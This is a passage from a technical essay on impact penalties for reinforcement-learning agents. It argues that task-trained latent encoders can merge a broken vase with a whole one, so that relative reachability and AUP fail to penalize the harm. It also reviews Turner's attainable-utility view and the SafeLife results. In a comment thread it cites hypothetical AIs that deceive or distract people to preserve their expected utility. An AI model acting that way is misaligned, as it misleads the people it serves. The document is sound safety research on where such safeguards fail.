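for every baseline b, because both sides apply the same function to the same inputs. If the vase is whole in s₁ and broken in s₂, the agent pays the same whichever state it brings about. If the baseline lies in that fiber too, the agent pays nothing, since a value-difference measure is zero when its two arguments are equal.

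RR now averages over descriptions. Swapping s₁ for s₂ changes none of the terms, and the average has no separate term for "this position with the vase whole", so losing access to that state can't affect it. AUP's Q-values now depend on the current description, the action and the descriptions that follow. If an action and the no-op lead into the same fiber, every difference Qᵢ∗(z, a) − Qᵢ∗(z, no-op) is zero, however many auxiliary rewards of this kind the designer adds.

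Inaction rollouts don't help if φ is a bisimulation. Two states in the same fiber then have the same probability of reaching each fiber at every later step, so their rollouts produce sequences of descriptions with the same distribution. If φ only preserves optimal Q-values, which is a weaker condition, merged states can lead to different descriptions later. A rollout from the true states could then reveal the difference, but one from their shared latent state could not.

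Retraining the encoder on the penalized reward doesn't undo the merge either. Suppose that φ is a bisimulation for the task, the environment is deterministic and the baseline is stepwise inaction. If φ merges two states, taking the same action in either one leads to the same next description. The two states also have the same baseline description, so the action gets the same penalty in both, as well as the same reward. φ is therefore a bisimulation for r − βd too, and training on the penalized reward gives the encoder no training signal to separate the two states.

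The same limit applies to penalties that differ from RR and AUP. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen state variables and penalizes them for changing the others. Its penalty is a weighted distance between the first state and the current one. The target variables have weight 0, and any other variable that ranges from 0 to k has weight λ/k. A change that no variable in the agent's state records therefore adds nothing to the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight during operation to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. If the scoring functions take only φ(s) as input, and φ merges a whole vase with a broken one, both get the same penalty at any weight.

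Some recent systems compare the effects of acting with those of inaction entirely inside a latent. The world model in *DWM* (2026) predicts how the latent would change if the agent did nothing at this step, and attributes the rest of the change to the action. A designer could use the size of that remainder as d. A vase that broke without changing the latent would then add nothing to the penalty.

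### The vase grid with the vase merged

If φ keeps only the robot's position in the earlier 3×3 grid, it is a bisimulation for the delivery task and reduces the 17 states to 9. The robot can get from any square to any other, so undiscounted RR over these 9 states is 0 both for entering the center and for stepping up.

Only one of the two auxiliary rewards, "be at the goal cell", is still a function of the description. It adds 0.9 for entering the center and 0.81 for stepping up, as before, and these amounts are now the entire AUP penalty.

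| | Full state, through the center | Full state, detour | Position only, through the center | Position only, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted RR, first move | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUP, first move | 5.45 | 0.405 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| AUP, whole route, discounted | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The gap of 0.09 on the first move reflects distances to the goal, not the vase. Over the whole route, the order reverses, because every move incurs a penalty between 0.81 and 1 and the detour has twice as many moves. The straight path returns 9 − 1.8β and the detour 7.29 − 3.0β, so the robot breaks the vase at every β up to 5 and stands still above that. A designer who starts with a high β and lowers it until the robot begins to act will get a robot that drives through the vase.

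Discounted RR also penalizes entering the center less than stepping up to the corner. With a discount of 0.9, the penalties are about 0.03 and 0.06, because entering the center takes the robot farther from three squares, counting the one it leaves, while stepping up takes it farther from six.

More auxiliary rewards of the same kind would make little difference. The robot can undo any change of position in one step, so no move can change the value of an auxiliary reward that ranges from 0 to 1 by more than 1, whereas breaking the vase changed the value of "vase intact" by 10 in the full state. Random rewards would almost certainly distinguish the whole-vase and broken-vase versions of a square if a number were drawn for each of the 17 full states. If a number is drawn only for each of the nine positions, both versions always get the same number, however many rewards are drawn.

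A hand-picked reward could still protect the vase indirectly. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 on every square except the center. The AUP penalty is then 1 for entering the center, 1 for leaving it, and 0 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour for any β above 0.9. But the designer has to know where the vase is, and the robot would keep avoiding the center after someone had moved the vase to a shelf.

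### What the auxiliary reward and the value function take as input

AUP uses two functions, which can take different inputs. The auxiliary reward scores each step, and the value function predicts how much of that reward the agent can still collect. The table gives the penalty that the "vase intact" reward adds when the robot enters the center, before averaging with any other auxiliary reward. Here q is the share of the training data in which the vase was whole.

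| Input to the auxiliary reward | Input to the value function | Charge if the vase is whole | Charge if it is already broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | Latent | 0 | 0 |
| Observations | Latent | 10q | 10q |
| Observations | Observations | 10 | 0 |

With the latent as the only input to both, AUP can't respond to the vase at all, as in the position-only grid.

In the middle row, the designer uses a camera to check the vase at every step but, to save computation, predicts values from the agent's existing latent. The auxiliary reward is now correct, but the value function must give a single number for each square, so at best it can average the returns in its data. Suppose it does, and the vase was whole in a share q of the recorded steps on the edge squares. Staying on the edge led to a return of 10 when the vase was whole and 0 when it was broken, which averages to 10q. Entering the center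 always led to 0. The penalty for entering the center is therefore 10q, whether the vase is currently whole or broken.

With q = 0.9, the robot receives a penalty of 9 for breaking the vase and another 9 each time it crosses the empty center afterwards. With q = 0.05, the penalty for breaking it is only 0.5. q is likely to be low if the data come from a robot trained only on deliveries, because such a robot breaks the vase on its first trip and makes all its later trips with the vase already broken. If the designer averages this penalty with the one from the goal-cell reward, as before, no β makes the robot take the detour when q is below about 0.19.

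Q-learning, which Turner and colleagues use for their auxiliary values, does worse on a merged latent. It updates each value using the next reward plus its current estimate for the following state, rather than the whole return. When the robot leaves the center, it is on an edge square again, and the estimate for an edge square is 10q even though the robot has just broken the vase. Entering the center is then worth 0.9² × 10q = 8.1q instead of 0, and the penalty falls from 10q to 1.9q. A β that produces the detour now exists only if q is above about 0.7.

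If the auxiliary reward and the value function each have their own encoder for the observations, AUP can respond to anything that the observations show and the auxiliary rewards depend on, even if the task latent leaves it out. In the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues used an auxiliary reward of this type, the output of an encoder that reduced each observation to one number. They trained the encoder on data from random exploration, not on the game's score. But a separate encoder can lose information too. If the only auxiliary reward is "be at the goal cell", training a value network on it does no more to preserve information about the vase than training the task encoder did.

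### Merging and splitting also change the weights in RR

An encoder that records whether the vase is whole can still distort RR, because RR is an average over states and the encoder determines how many states there are. In the full grid, the penalty for breaking the vase is 8/17, or 0.47. Suppose the robot can also turn the vase to face any of four directions, and the encoder records which. There are now 32 whole-vase states and 9 broken-vase states, and the penalty rises to 32/41, or 0.78. Suppose instead that the encoder ignores the direction but records which of four places the shards lie in, and that the robot can sweep them from one place to another. There are then 8 whole-vase states and 36 broken-vase states, and the penalty falls to 8/44, or 0.18, although the harm is the same in all three cases.

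An encoder trained for a task makes fine distinctions where the task needs them, so RR would give most weight to the parts of the world that the task already covers. The state weights that Krakovna and colleagues suggested could correct for this, because a designer can give each of the many shard states less weight. But weights can't correct for a merge, because if the whole vase and the broken vase share a description, they also share a weight.

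### Why reward-shaped training removes side effects

An encoder that is allowed to merge two states may still keep them separate, but much of the research on learned representations aims to remove information that the task doesn't need, for good practical reasons. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained the world-model agent Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run, using models of half, normal and double size. Size made little difference when the background was plain. With a complex background, performance was much worse and improved with size, although the task was no harder. They concluded that the models were using most of their capacity to represent the background.

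*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts the information in an environment by whether the agent can influence it and whether it affects the reward. In the paper's example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and reward-relevant. The person can't control the weather, though it affects the sunlight. A plane crossing the sky is neither controllable nor relevant. A bird resting nearby is controllable, since opening the curtain frightens it away, but it doesn't affect the amount of sunlight. The paper treats everything except the curtain as noise that the agent can ignore, because the best plan is to open the curtain whatever the weather, the plane and the bird are doing.

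The frightened bird is also a side effect. An agent can only cause changes in things it can influence, and a harm that the reward ignores is reward-irrelevant unless it affects the task in some other way. Side effects of the kind that impact penalties are meant to catch therefore belong with the bird. Wang and colleagues compare what several methods keep:

| Method | Curtain (controllable, relevant) | Bird (controllable, irrelevant) | Weather (uncontrollable, relevant) | Plane (uncontrollable, irrelevant) |
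|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction, as in Dreamer | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Bisimulation | Kept | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| Task Informed Abstractions | Kept | Varies | Kept | Varies |
| Denoised MDP, two-part version | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Denoised MDP, three-part version | Kept | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The three-part version of their method divides the latent into x, y and z. The part y changes independently of the agent's actions but may add to the reward. The part z can depend on the actions and on everything else, but it influences only itself. Together, the three parts must reconstruct the observations and predict the reward. Training also adds a loss term that grows with the information in x, which pushes information out of x whenever y or z can hold it instead. The policy then takes only x as input. The vase in the grid fits the definition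 of z, since the robot can break it and its condition affects neither the robot's movement nor the reward.

One of their test environments, RoboDesk, has a more realistic equivalent. A simulated arm presses a green button on a desk to turn a television picture green. Wang and colleagues classify the arm, the button, the desk light and the green tint as controllable and reward-relevant, and the blocks, the handle and the other movable objects on the desk as controllable and reward-irrelevant. An arm that swept the blocks aside on its way to the button would disturb only things that the three-part version is designed to leave out of x.

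Fu and colleagues split the latent in two. A task model learns to predict the reward, and a distractor model learns features from which the reward is hard to predict. The two models reconstruct the image together, but the policy trains on the task model alone. Both models take the agent's actions as input, so the part that the policy ignores can include things the agent changes. Fu and colleagues still use the task to decide what to keep. They wanted a middle course because, in their view, reconstruction captures too much and reward prediction captures too little to choose the best action. For example, a humanoid's center of mass may be enough to predict its reward for moving forward, but choosing its next movement may require the whole pose.

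Some newer methods learn to drop variables using only the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, multiply each state variable by a learned number between 0 and 1 before it enters the agent's networks. They tested this method on 12 simulated control tasks, adding 40 irrelevant variables to each task's state. Half of these were random noise. The other half were fixed linear functions of the agent's current action, so the agent controlled them completely. The method generally gave the irrelevant variables lower weights than the relevant ones, and it brought performance closer to that of agents that received only the relevant variables.

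Senapati and Hanna also analyze a linear regression with one irrelevant input. They show that the input slows learning even when every update uses the exact average over unlimited data. If the same holds for larger networks, collecting more data would not remove the advantage of dropping irrelevant variables.

### Published warnings

Saisubramanian and colleagues write in their survey that an agent's state representation may include only the features relevant to its task, which can limit its ability to learn about side effects and avoid them. They note that attainable-utility and future-task methods assume a representation good enough to calculate the deviations. These methods therefore don't directly apply where the agent's representation doesn't match the environment. The survey's comparison of methods also lists observable side effects as a condition for RR, the 2019 version of AUP and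 the future-task reward.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe environment shaping as an alternative that leaves the agent's representation unchanged. A person makes simple changes to the surroundings so that the agent does less damage, while the agent still optimizes its task without any information about side effects. In the vase example, the owner could move the vase out of the robot's way. This requires a user who is able and willing to rearrange the environment, and Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it unsuitable if the agent's model and policy change often.

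*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) makes a similar point about symbolic planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. The program's model describes the world with fluents, which are facts that can change, such as whether there is oil on a particular square. People used to write the model and the goal together, so the model mostly contained what the goal was about. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may not know which fluents exist, or the model may have no fluent for a given side effect. The person then can't directly make avoiding the side effect part of the goal, even if they foresee it.

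In their example, a robot truck leaks oil as it drives to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner that minimizes the number of changed fluents, or one that checks which goals the animals can still reach, can reduce the harm by having the truck clean a few squares. It can do this only because the researchers wrote fluents for oil into the model by hand. Without those fluents, the planner could not distinguish a route that leaves oil everywhere from a clean one.

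Klassen and colleagues also suggest that a general-purpose learned model with a very large vocabulary might include side effects that no person had thought of, which a planner could then try to avoid. They call for more work on learning an action's effects beyond those that matter for one objective, and warn that otherwise safety methods "will be inadequate on learned representations." Their position paper supports this warning with reasoning rather than experiments on learned models.

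### Limits of the argument

The fiber argument shows that a penalty can miss a harm, but it assumes that φ merges the harmful state with a harmless one. A task reward permits this merging but does not require it. Bisimulation allows an encoder to merge the two vase states, but an encoder that keeps them apart does equally well at the task. How often trained encoders merge such states in practice has to be measured.

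Trained encoders may merge less than the theory allows. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the two-part version, which keeps controllable but irrelevant information such as the blocks. The three-part version took longer to train (26 hours against 23 on one task) and sometimes performed worse. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) reports that Denoised MDPs separate relevant from irrelevant information, but with higher variance and only moderate performance when there are distractions.

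The weights that Senapati and Hanna's method learns are often far from zero. On one of the easier tasks, all but two of them settled near 0 or 1, but on a harder swimming task they stayed in between. A weight of 0.01 on the vase's condition doesn't merge any states, and a network could in principle scale the difference back up, but a penalty based on distances would still nearly vanish. Under the variant of RR that gives credit of e^(−δ) for reaching a state at distance δ from the target, a robot with a broken vase would get 99% credit for reaching each whole-vase state. The penalty for breaking the vase would fall from 0.47 to about 0.005.

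The experiments on distractors also provide little evidence about lasting harms. Most of the distractors are background videos, flickering lights, shaky cameras and random numbers, which an agent can ignore without doing harm. Senapati and Hanna's controllable variables depend only on the current action, so no action can change them permanently. In one set of environments, Fu and colleagues turned off collisions between objects, so a block the agent pushed couldn't knock the distractor blocks out of place.

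Information the policy ignores may still exist elsewhere in the system. A trained three-part Denoised MDP still has z, and Fu and colleagues' agent still has its distractor model. A designer could compute the penalty on those latents as well, and the fiber argument would then apply only to what the whole model had merged. The policy would also need access to those latents, because an agent that can't tell whether the vase is whole can't tell when crossing the center will be penalized.

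Finally, the argument covers only harms that never affect the task. If shards slow the robot down, for example, the encoder has to represent them, and the penalty can then respond to them.

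## The view that preserving attainable value needs little from the representation

The fiber argument assumes that an impact penalty should measure changes in the state of the world. Alexander Turner, who led the work on AUP, thinks this is a mistake. In his view, an event has an impact on an agent if it changes the agent's ability to get what it wants, which he calls attainable utility, regardless of how much of the world the event changes. If he is right, a penalty on changes in attainable utility may need much less from the agent's representation than RR does.

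### Impact as a change in what someone can get

*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), by Turner, who writes on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, argues mostly from thought experiments. In one, you have no idea what anything is made of but can still get through the day, and you receive a $20,000 bonus. You then imagine receiving the same bonus with your ordinary knowledge of the world. Turner predicts that the bonus feels equally big in both cases, although your description of the world is very different.

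Turner's second case is a person who reads a physics textbook and concludes that love can't exist because there are only particles. If people judged impact by a fixed function of the world's state, such a crisis would not change their judgments. Turner recalls being unsure what was a big deal during a crisis of his own, which he attributes to no longer knowing whether there was anything he wanted to attain.

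Turner's third case compares two choices. One rotates a huge shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach. The other ruins the planet, except for what you need to survive. Almost anyone would call the second choice worse, but if the state is described literally, RR gives the first the maximum penalty because none of the earlier states can be reached again. Krakovna and colleagues' state weights could correct this by giving the distant stars no weight. Turner replies that reachability weighted by how much people care is a more roundabout version of his own theory.

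These cases are evidence about how people judge impact, and Turner says in the comments under the post that the theory is descriptive and doesn't yet specify what to build. AUP is his proposal for what to build. The theory concerns people's ability to get what they want, but AUP's penalty measures the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, which Turner uses as a stand-in. One ability can change without the other. For example, a factory robot that pours solvent down a drain may lose nothing it could ever use, while the people downstream lose their drinking water.

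### How good an ontology AUP needs

Turner objects that RR needs both a sensible description of world states and a distance that measures how much each difference between them matters, and he doubts that either has a simple solution. His condition for attainable utility is looser. The ontology, meaning the set of things that a description treats as existing, must let you represent what you care about and must not be "ridiculous". His example of a ridiculous ontology is one in which everything is a single state.

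His original version of AUP uses sequences of actions and observations instead of states. The auxiliary goals assign scores to these sequences, and the agent's model predicts the next observation from the history so far. For each goal, the agent estimates the best score it could still get if it acts and the best it could still get if it does nothing, and the penalty adds up the differences. The calculation is the same whether designers think of the world as made of vases or of particles.

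Turner's formulation doesn't have to describe the world's state because it assumes the model predicts observations accurately. But a latent trained only on task reward may not support those predictions. MuZero's learned model predicts rewards, values and policies, so a planner that has only this model can't work out how well it could do at a goal defined on camera images. It could with a model that also predicts the images.

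After discussing AUP with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, Krakovna worked out how far its independence from the ontology extends. Suppose the coarsest description that still determines the true reward, meaning one that includes everything people care about, records whether there is a vase in the room, and one auxiliary goal rewards having a vase. A finer description that distinguishes green vases from blue ones leaves the penalty unchanged, as long as both colors still earn the reward. But if designers draw new random rewards for the finer description, green and blue vases get different rewards, and the penalty changes. A description that merges all states makes the penalty zero for every action. Krakovna also concluded that RR has the same invariance if it measures the reachability of sets of states, so AUP has no advantage here.

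Turner's condition and the fiber argument therefore lead to the same conclusion about the position-only grid. Recording only the robot's position leaves out the vase, even though it is ideal for deliveries. Turner's condition refers to what people care about, but the task reward determines what a reward-shaped encoder has to keep.

Kaj Sotala's comment on TurnTrout's post helps explain why merging states seems harmless in human thought. A pile of money on the Moon and a pile at Alpha Centauri are equally out of reach, so a person can use one concept, unreachable money, for both. Moving the pile between them then has little impact. This is a state abstraction based on attainable value, and it works because the person merging the states is also the one whose values count. But a delivery robot that merges states this way uses its delivery reward to decide which differences matter.

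### Why a few random goals might protect the true one

The more ambitious part of Turner's case is that designers don't have to know what people care about. Turner and colleagues observed in 2019 that an agent's abilities to achieve seemingly unrelated goals often rise and fall together. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, and spilled paint gets in the way of every objective that needs a clean factory floor. If the optimal values of many reward functions are correlated in this way, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one. In his 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner still describes this as a hope.

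The hypothesis relies on different goals requiring the same means. Most goals require time, energy, freedom to move and an agent that is still switched on, so an action that loses these makes most goals harder to achieve, while gaining more of them makes most goals easier. Turner calls power a common currency for achieving goals, and expects large changes in it to be detectable even with a random set of auxiliary goals.

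Turner and colleagues cited as evidence how few rewards they needed. They argued that if goals were uncorrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of random rewards before one resembled "don't have side effects". But five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner.

The vase grid suggests a simpler explanation for why about five random goals may be enough. If a goal assigns each of the 17 full states a random reward between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is very close to 1, the best policy is to go to the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there. Breaking the vase removes 8 of the 17 states, so it lowers the value of a random goal whenever the best state is among those 8, which has a probability of 47%. With five random goals, the probability that at least one loses value is 96%. This probability is high because the world is small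 and almost half of its states depend on the vase.

In a larger world, breaking the vase still lowers the best attainable reward under random goals, but by very little. The average loss in the original grid is 0.044 per step. If the room also has ten lamps that the robot can switch on and off, there are 17,408 states, and the robot can still reach 9,216 of them after breaking the vase. The best of 9,216 random numbers is almost as high as the best of 17,408, so the average loss falls to about 0.00005 per step.

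Turner has used similar reasoning to defend AUP. He considers a case where the auxiliary goals are randomly weighted sums of the pixels from the agent's camera, and someone paints part of a wall yellow. The agent can still do almost as well on a goal that counts yellow pixels as bad, because it can look at another part of the room. He takes this to suggest that AUP would penalize the paint only slightly, while still heavily penalizing an agent that wrecks the whole environment. But the agent can also look away from a broken vase, so the same reasoning suggests that AUP would penalize breaking it only slightly.

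The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for harms to things an agent needs for nearly any goal. A task-trained encoder will usually have to represent those things, because its own task depends on them too. A robot can't deliver boxes if its battery is flat or someone has switched it off, so an encoder that predicts delivery rewards needs to represent both conditions. For harms of this kind, AUP may need little beyond what the task already provides. The encoder may leave out the vase, however, because the robot doesn't use it for anything.

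Turner's emphasis fits this division. He avoided vase examples early in his series of posts and suspects that they are popular because people think about impact in the wrong way. His main concern is catastrophe caused by agents that gain power. When he first proposed AUP, he expected that near-term agents would need auxiliary goals related to what they should be careful about, and that only much more capable agents would do well with random goals.

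### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues' 2020 tests in SafeLife are the best evidence that AUP can work with very simple auxiliary goals. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on how many of its neighbors are alive. An agent moves across the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. The Game of Life rules don't change the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by coming close.

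Some patterns consist of green cells, which don't affect the task reward. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with the arrangement that would have developed without the agent. The score measures how far green cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

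The researchers built the auxiliary reward in three steps:

1. An agent took 100,000 random steps, and the researchers saved what was on the screen.
2. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, to squeeze each image into one number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
3. They trained a network for a further million steps to estimate the Q-values of this reward, and then fixed it.

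A new agent then trained on the task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty applied. The penalty's weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent could learn the task before side effects were heavily penalized.

The comparison included five conditions. Two used standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, with no penalty. The third was AUP, trained with PPO. The fourth replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, a randomly weighted sum of the brightness values in a shrunken image. The fifth, which the paper calls Naive, penalized every cell that differed from its starting value. The agent earned reward for keeping gray cells alive in marked areas in three tasks, and for removing red cells in the fourth, prune-still-easy. The researchers generally used four sets of eight levels for each task and averaged over several random seeds.

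| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher | Side effects similar to DQN's |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | Similar | Same as PPO on both measures |
| append-still, with more green cells | 63% | Lower | Slightly worse than AUP on both measures |
| append-spawn, with random sources of yellow cells | 39% | 111% | 52% of PPO's side effects, with the same reward as AUP |

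The paper is inconsistent about how well the random projection did on append-spawn. It describes the result as extremely poor in one sentence, but the 48% reduction and the later discussion both suggest otherwise.

Naive caused fewer side effects than AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still, but it earned less reward on every task. It had an advantage on side effects because nothing moves by itself in three of the four tasks, so its penalty nearly matched the hidden score. On append-spawn, where yellow cells keep appearing, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. AUP lets an agent move a crate that it can put back later, while Naive penalizes that move like any other change.

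In a second set of runs, on append-still-easy, Turner and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary rewards (one, two, four or eight) and the size of the latents (1, 4, 16 or 64 dimensions). They expected more auxiliary rewards to help, as in the gridworlds, but agents with more than two did poorly. Larger latents also tended to produce more side effects. The researchers found that rewards based on larger latents were harder to learn, which probably made the Q-values less accurate. Averaging over more auxiliary rewards doesn't remove such errors, because AUP takes the absolute value of each difference before averaging, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

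In these runs, the standard AUP settings kept 98% of PPO's reward but left just over half of its side effects, compared with 27.8% of side effects left in the main experiment on the same task. Turner and colleagues report that performance seems sensitive to which levels the generator produces. Still, for each number of training levels, even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than PPO. With a new level in every episode, a 16-dimensional latent could reduce side effects substantially without lowering reward. Raising the final penalty weight to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

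### What the SafeLife result says about latents

SafeLife is weaker evidence than it first appears that AUP tolerates a very poor representation. One number can't record the position of every green cell, but that number is only the auxiliary reward. An appendix explains that the researchers trained the auxiliary rewards on shrunken game screens, while all other learning used SafeLife's internal state. The network that predicted how much of the reward the agent could still collect therefore had far more information than the reward contains. Two situations that the encoder maps to the same number can still have different Q-values when they lead to different screens later.

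The task reward didn't shape the encoder either, so training didn't push it to drop green cells because they earned no points. Of the three cases in the previous section, the SafeLife experiment tests AUP in the one where both the auxiliary reward and its value function have separate inputs. It doesn't include the merged latent that the fiber argument describes.

SafeLife is also favorable to a goal based on the screen because living cells fill much of the picture, and the side effects happen to those cells. A single number summarizing the screen's brightness is therefore likely to depend at least loosely on the things the agent might destroy. A one-number summary of a living room, by contrast, might mainly track the daylight or the direction the robot is facing.

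Turner and colleagues suggest the correlated-goals hypothesis as one explanation for AUP's success here. They suspect that destroying patterns lowers the optimal value of many rewards, so the optimal value of any one reward is likely to fall. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped guide learning, since AUP agents learned faster than PPO agents once task training began. They don't know why one auxiliary reward was enough in a game with billions of states when a small gridworld needed about five. It is also unclear why preserving four random goals should do worse than preserving one, if preserving a goal protects others only through shared means.

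Turner and colleagues mention several other limits. AUP regularizes only the agent's final policy, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. Some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing. An agent's distant effects may not change its auxiliary values. They also had not tested AUP in partially observable settings, where the agent's observations don't determine the state. In 2019 they had speculated that a few auxiliary goals somewhat related to the task would be enough in such settings. Their example is an agent that first learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. Designers could keep the Q-functions from this training and use them in the penalty when the agent takes on a bigger job.

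This proposal would get around a reward-shaped task latent, because a Q-function trained on handling vases has to use information about vases. The Q-function would have to keep its own encoder, or at least one that later task training doesn't overwrite. But the designers would also have to think of vases, and much of AUP's appeal was that they wouldn't need to.

Nobody appears to have published a test of AUP on a latent trained for the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which recently built on AUP, lists the need to compute optimal auxiliary Q-functions as one of its limitations.

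### Does AUP need to know what people value?

A commenter on TurnTrout's post raised a problem with defining impact by what people want. To tell whether an action has a large impact, an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and of the concepts people use. Without this, it would either do nothing or make many mistakes. And if researchers could teach an AI human values, it isn't clear what a theory of impact would add.

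Matthew Barnett replied that an agent might cause a catastrophe by maximizing a slightly wrong objective, but would probably not fail in the same way if it maximized some other objective and used slightly wrong goals only to calculate its penalty. AUP would then need less progress on value learning than a full solution does. Barnett pointed to the gridworld result that AUP tends to preserve the ability to pursue the correct reward even when the auxiliary set doesn't include it. Turner agreed and added that the approach he found most promising wouldn't need value learning at all. In later posts, he described that approach as telling an agent to do its task without gaining power.

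The vase grid supports Barnett's point for measurement errors. Suppose the "vase intact" reward comes from a detector that is wrong one time in ten, whether the vase is whole or broken. The robot can then expect to collect 9 while the vase is whole and 1 after breaking it, so the penalty falls from 10 to 8, which still protects the vase. But if the concept is missing, so that none of the auxiliary goals depends on the vase, directly or through something else, the penalty for breaking it is 0, and improving the accuracy of the other goals doesn't help. A reward-shaped latent can cause this failure even when the designer wrote down the right auxiliary reward, because the value function can't distinguish states where the reward is attainable from states where it no longer is.

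Turner's dissertation later made the role of human objectives explicit by modeling the problem as a game between a person and an AI. The AI doesn't know its objective at first, and the person communicates it later. Until then, the AI does best by maintaining its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. Turner presents this as a formal account of what side-effect penalties are for. But using plausible objectives instead of random ones requires more of the AI's representation, because if a later objective might involve the vase, the AI has to represent the vase before anyone mentions it.

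### Penalties on beliefs

Real agents are often unsure which state they are in, and it isn't obvious which values AUP should then preserve. In the comments under Turner's post, John Wentworth points out that people's goals refer to variables in their own models of the world, and some of these may not correspond to anything real. His example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI could deceive this person to preserve the happiness they expect the ghosts to have, but it can't preserve the ghosts' actual happiness, because there are no ghosts. Turner accepted that attainable utility isn't yet precise enough to serve as an explicit objective. He added the case of an AI that distracts people who are about to realize they are heading for a cliff, because the discovery would lower their estimate of what they can attain.

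The belief-based AUP term in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* deals with the agent's own uncertainty. Let b be the agent's probability distribution over true states before an action, and b′ the distribution after it. With k auxiliary utilities uᵢ, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

(1/k) · Σ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|,

where E_b stands for the average over states S drawn from b. The penalty is one of five terms in the agent's utility. It ranks below deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch and telling the truth, and above the task.

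Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the vase is whole and knows that entering the center will break it. If "vase intact" is the only auxiliary utility, its expected value drops from 0.9 to 0, and the penalty is 0.9. On the next crossing the robot already believes that the vase is broken, so the penalty is 0. A value function on the position-only latent couldn't make this adjustment and gave the same penalty on every crossing. The belief version does better because the robot's beliefs must include the condition of the vase, even when the robot is uncertain about it.

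The definition's baseline is a separate problem. It assumes that the world stays exactly as it is when the agent does nothing, so in a world that changes by itself, the agent would also be penalized for changes it didn't cause. In the Sushi environment, the agent would again have a reason to take the dish away.

The paper proposes measuring AUP for today's language models as a distance in latent space, computed in a single pass through the network. It states, without reporting an experiment, that this works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens and that longer tasks with tools will need richer training data. If the latent representation is the same for an intact vase and a broken one, the distance between them is 0.

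The paper proves that its guarantees still hold when the learned versions of the five terms contain some error. The probability of failure in a single step is at most Cε, where ε grows with the largest error in the agent's learned utility for any history, and C depends on how the designer weights the terms. In the merged vase example above, the true penalty is 0.9 and the learned one is 0. Under the paper's definitions, that difference alone makes Cε greater than 3.6. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here. To use the theorem, a designer would first have to show that the latent keeps every distinction on which the auxiliary utilities depend.

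## The view that the representation should keep everything the agent can change

Training on the task reward can let an encoder leave out the vase. One proposal is to train the encoder to keep everything the agent's actions can change, and to compute RR or AUP on the resulting representation. The training signal can instead be the image, the agent's own actions, a large family of rewards, or the order in which events happen.

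### Reconstructing the image

Zhang and colleagues prove that value functions and safety conditions carry over between a full system and its abstraction if the encoder preserves the transitions and the system's output at each step. This is the bisimulation standard when the output is the reward, and it is much stricter when the output is the whole camera image. In the image case, any auxiliary reward that depends only on the image has the same Q-values on the latent as on the full state, so AUP gives the same penalty on both. An encoder would meet the stricter standard if a decoder could reconstruct every image exactly from the latent and the latent also predicted its own successor.

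Real decoders fall short of this, especially for small or low-contrast objects. The usual training loss sums squared errors over all pixels, so an object's weight in the loss grows with its size and contrast. In a 64×64-pixel image, a vase that covers 4×6 pixels takes up 0.6% of the area. An encoder with limited capacity therefore reduces the loss more by representing the wall's shade accurately than by representing the vase.

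Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, used a real robot arm that moved between nine positions in front of a television, color-changing lights and people walking past. An autoencoder trained on the camera images merged arm positions that looked alike, even though the agent controlled the arm, and its latent representation also captured the distractions. An auxiliary reward computed from such a representation might mostly track the television.

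Little of the information in an image concerns control. For example, Lamb and colleagues note that a 1993 video game grew from 8 MB to 5.8 GB when it was re-released in 2019 with new graphics but similar gameplay.

### Predicting the agent's actions

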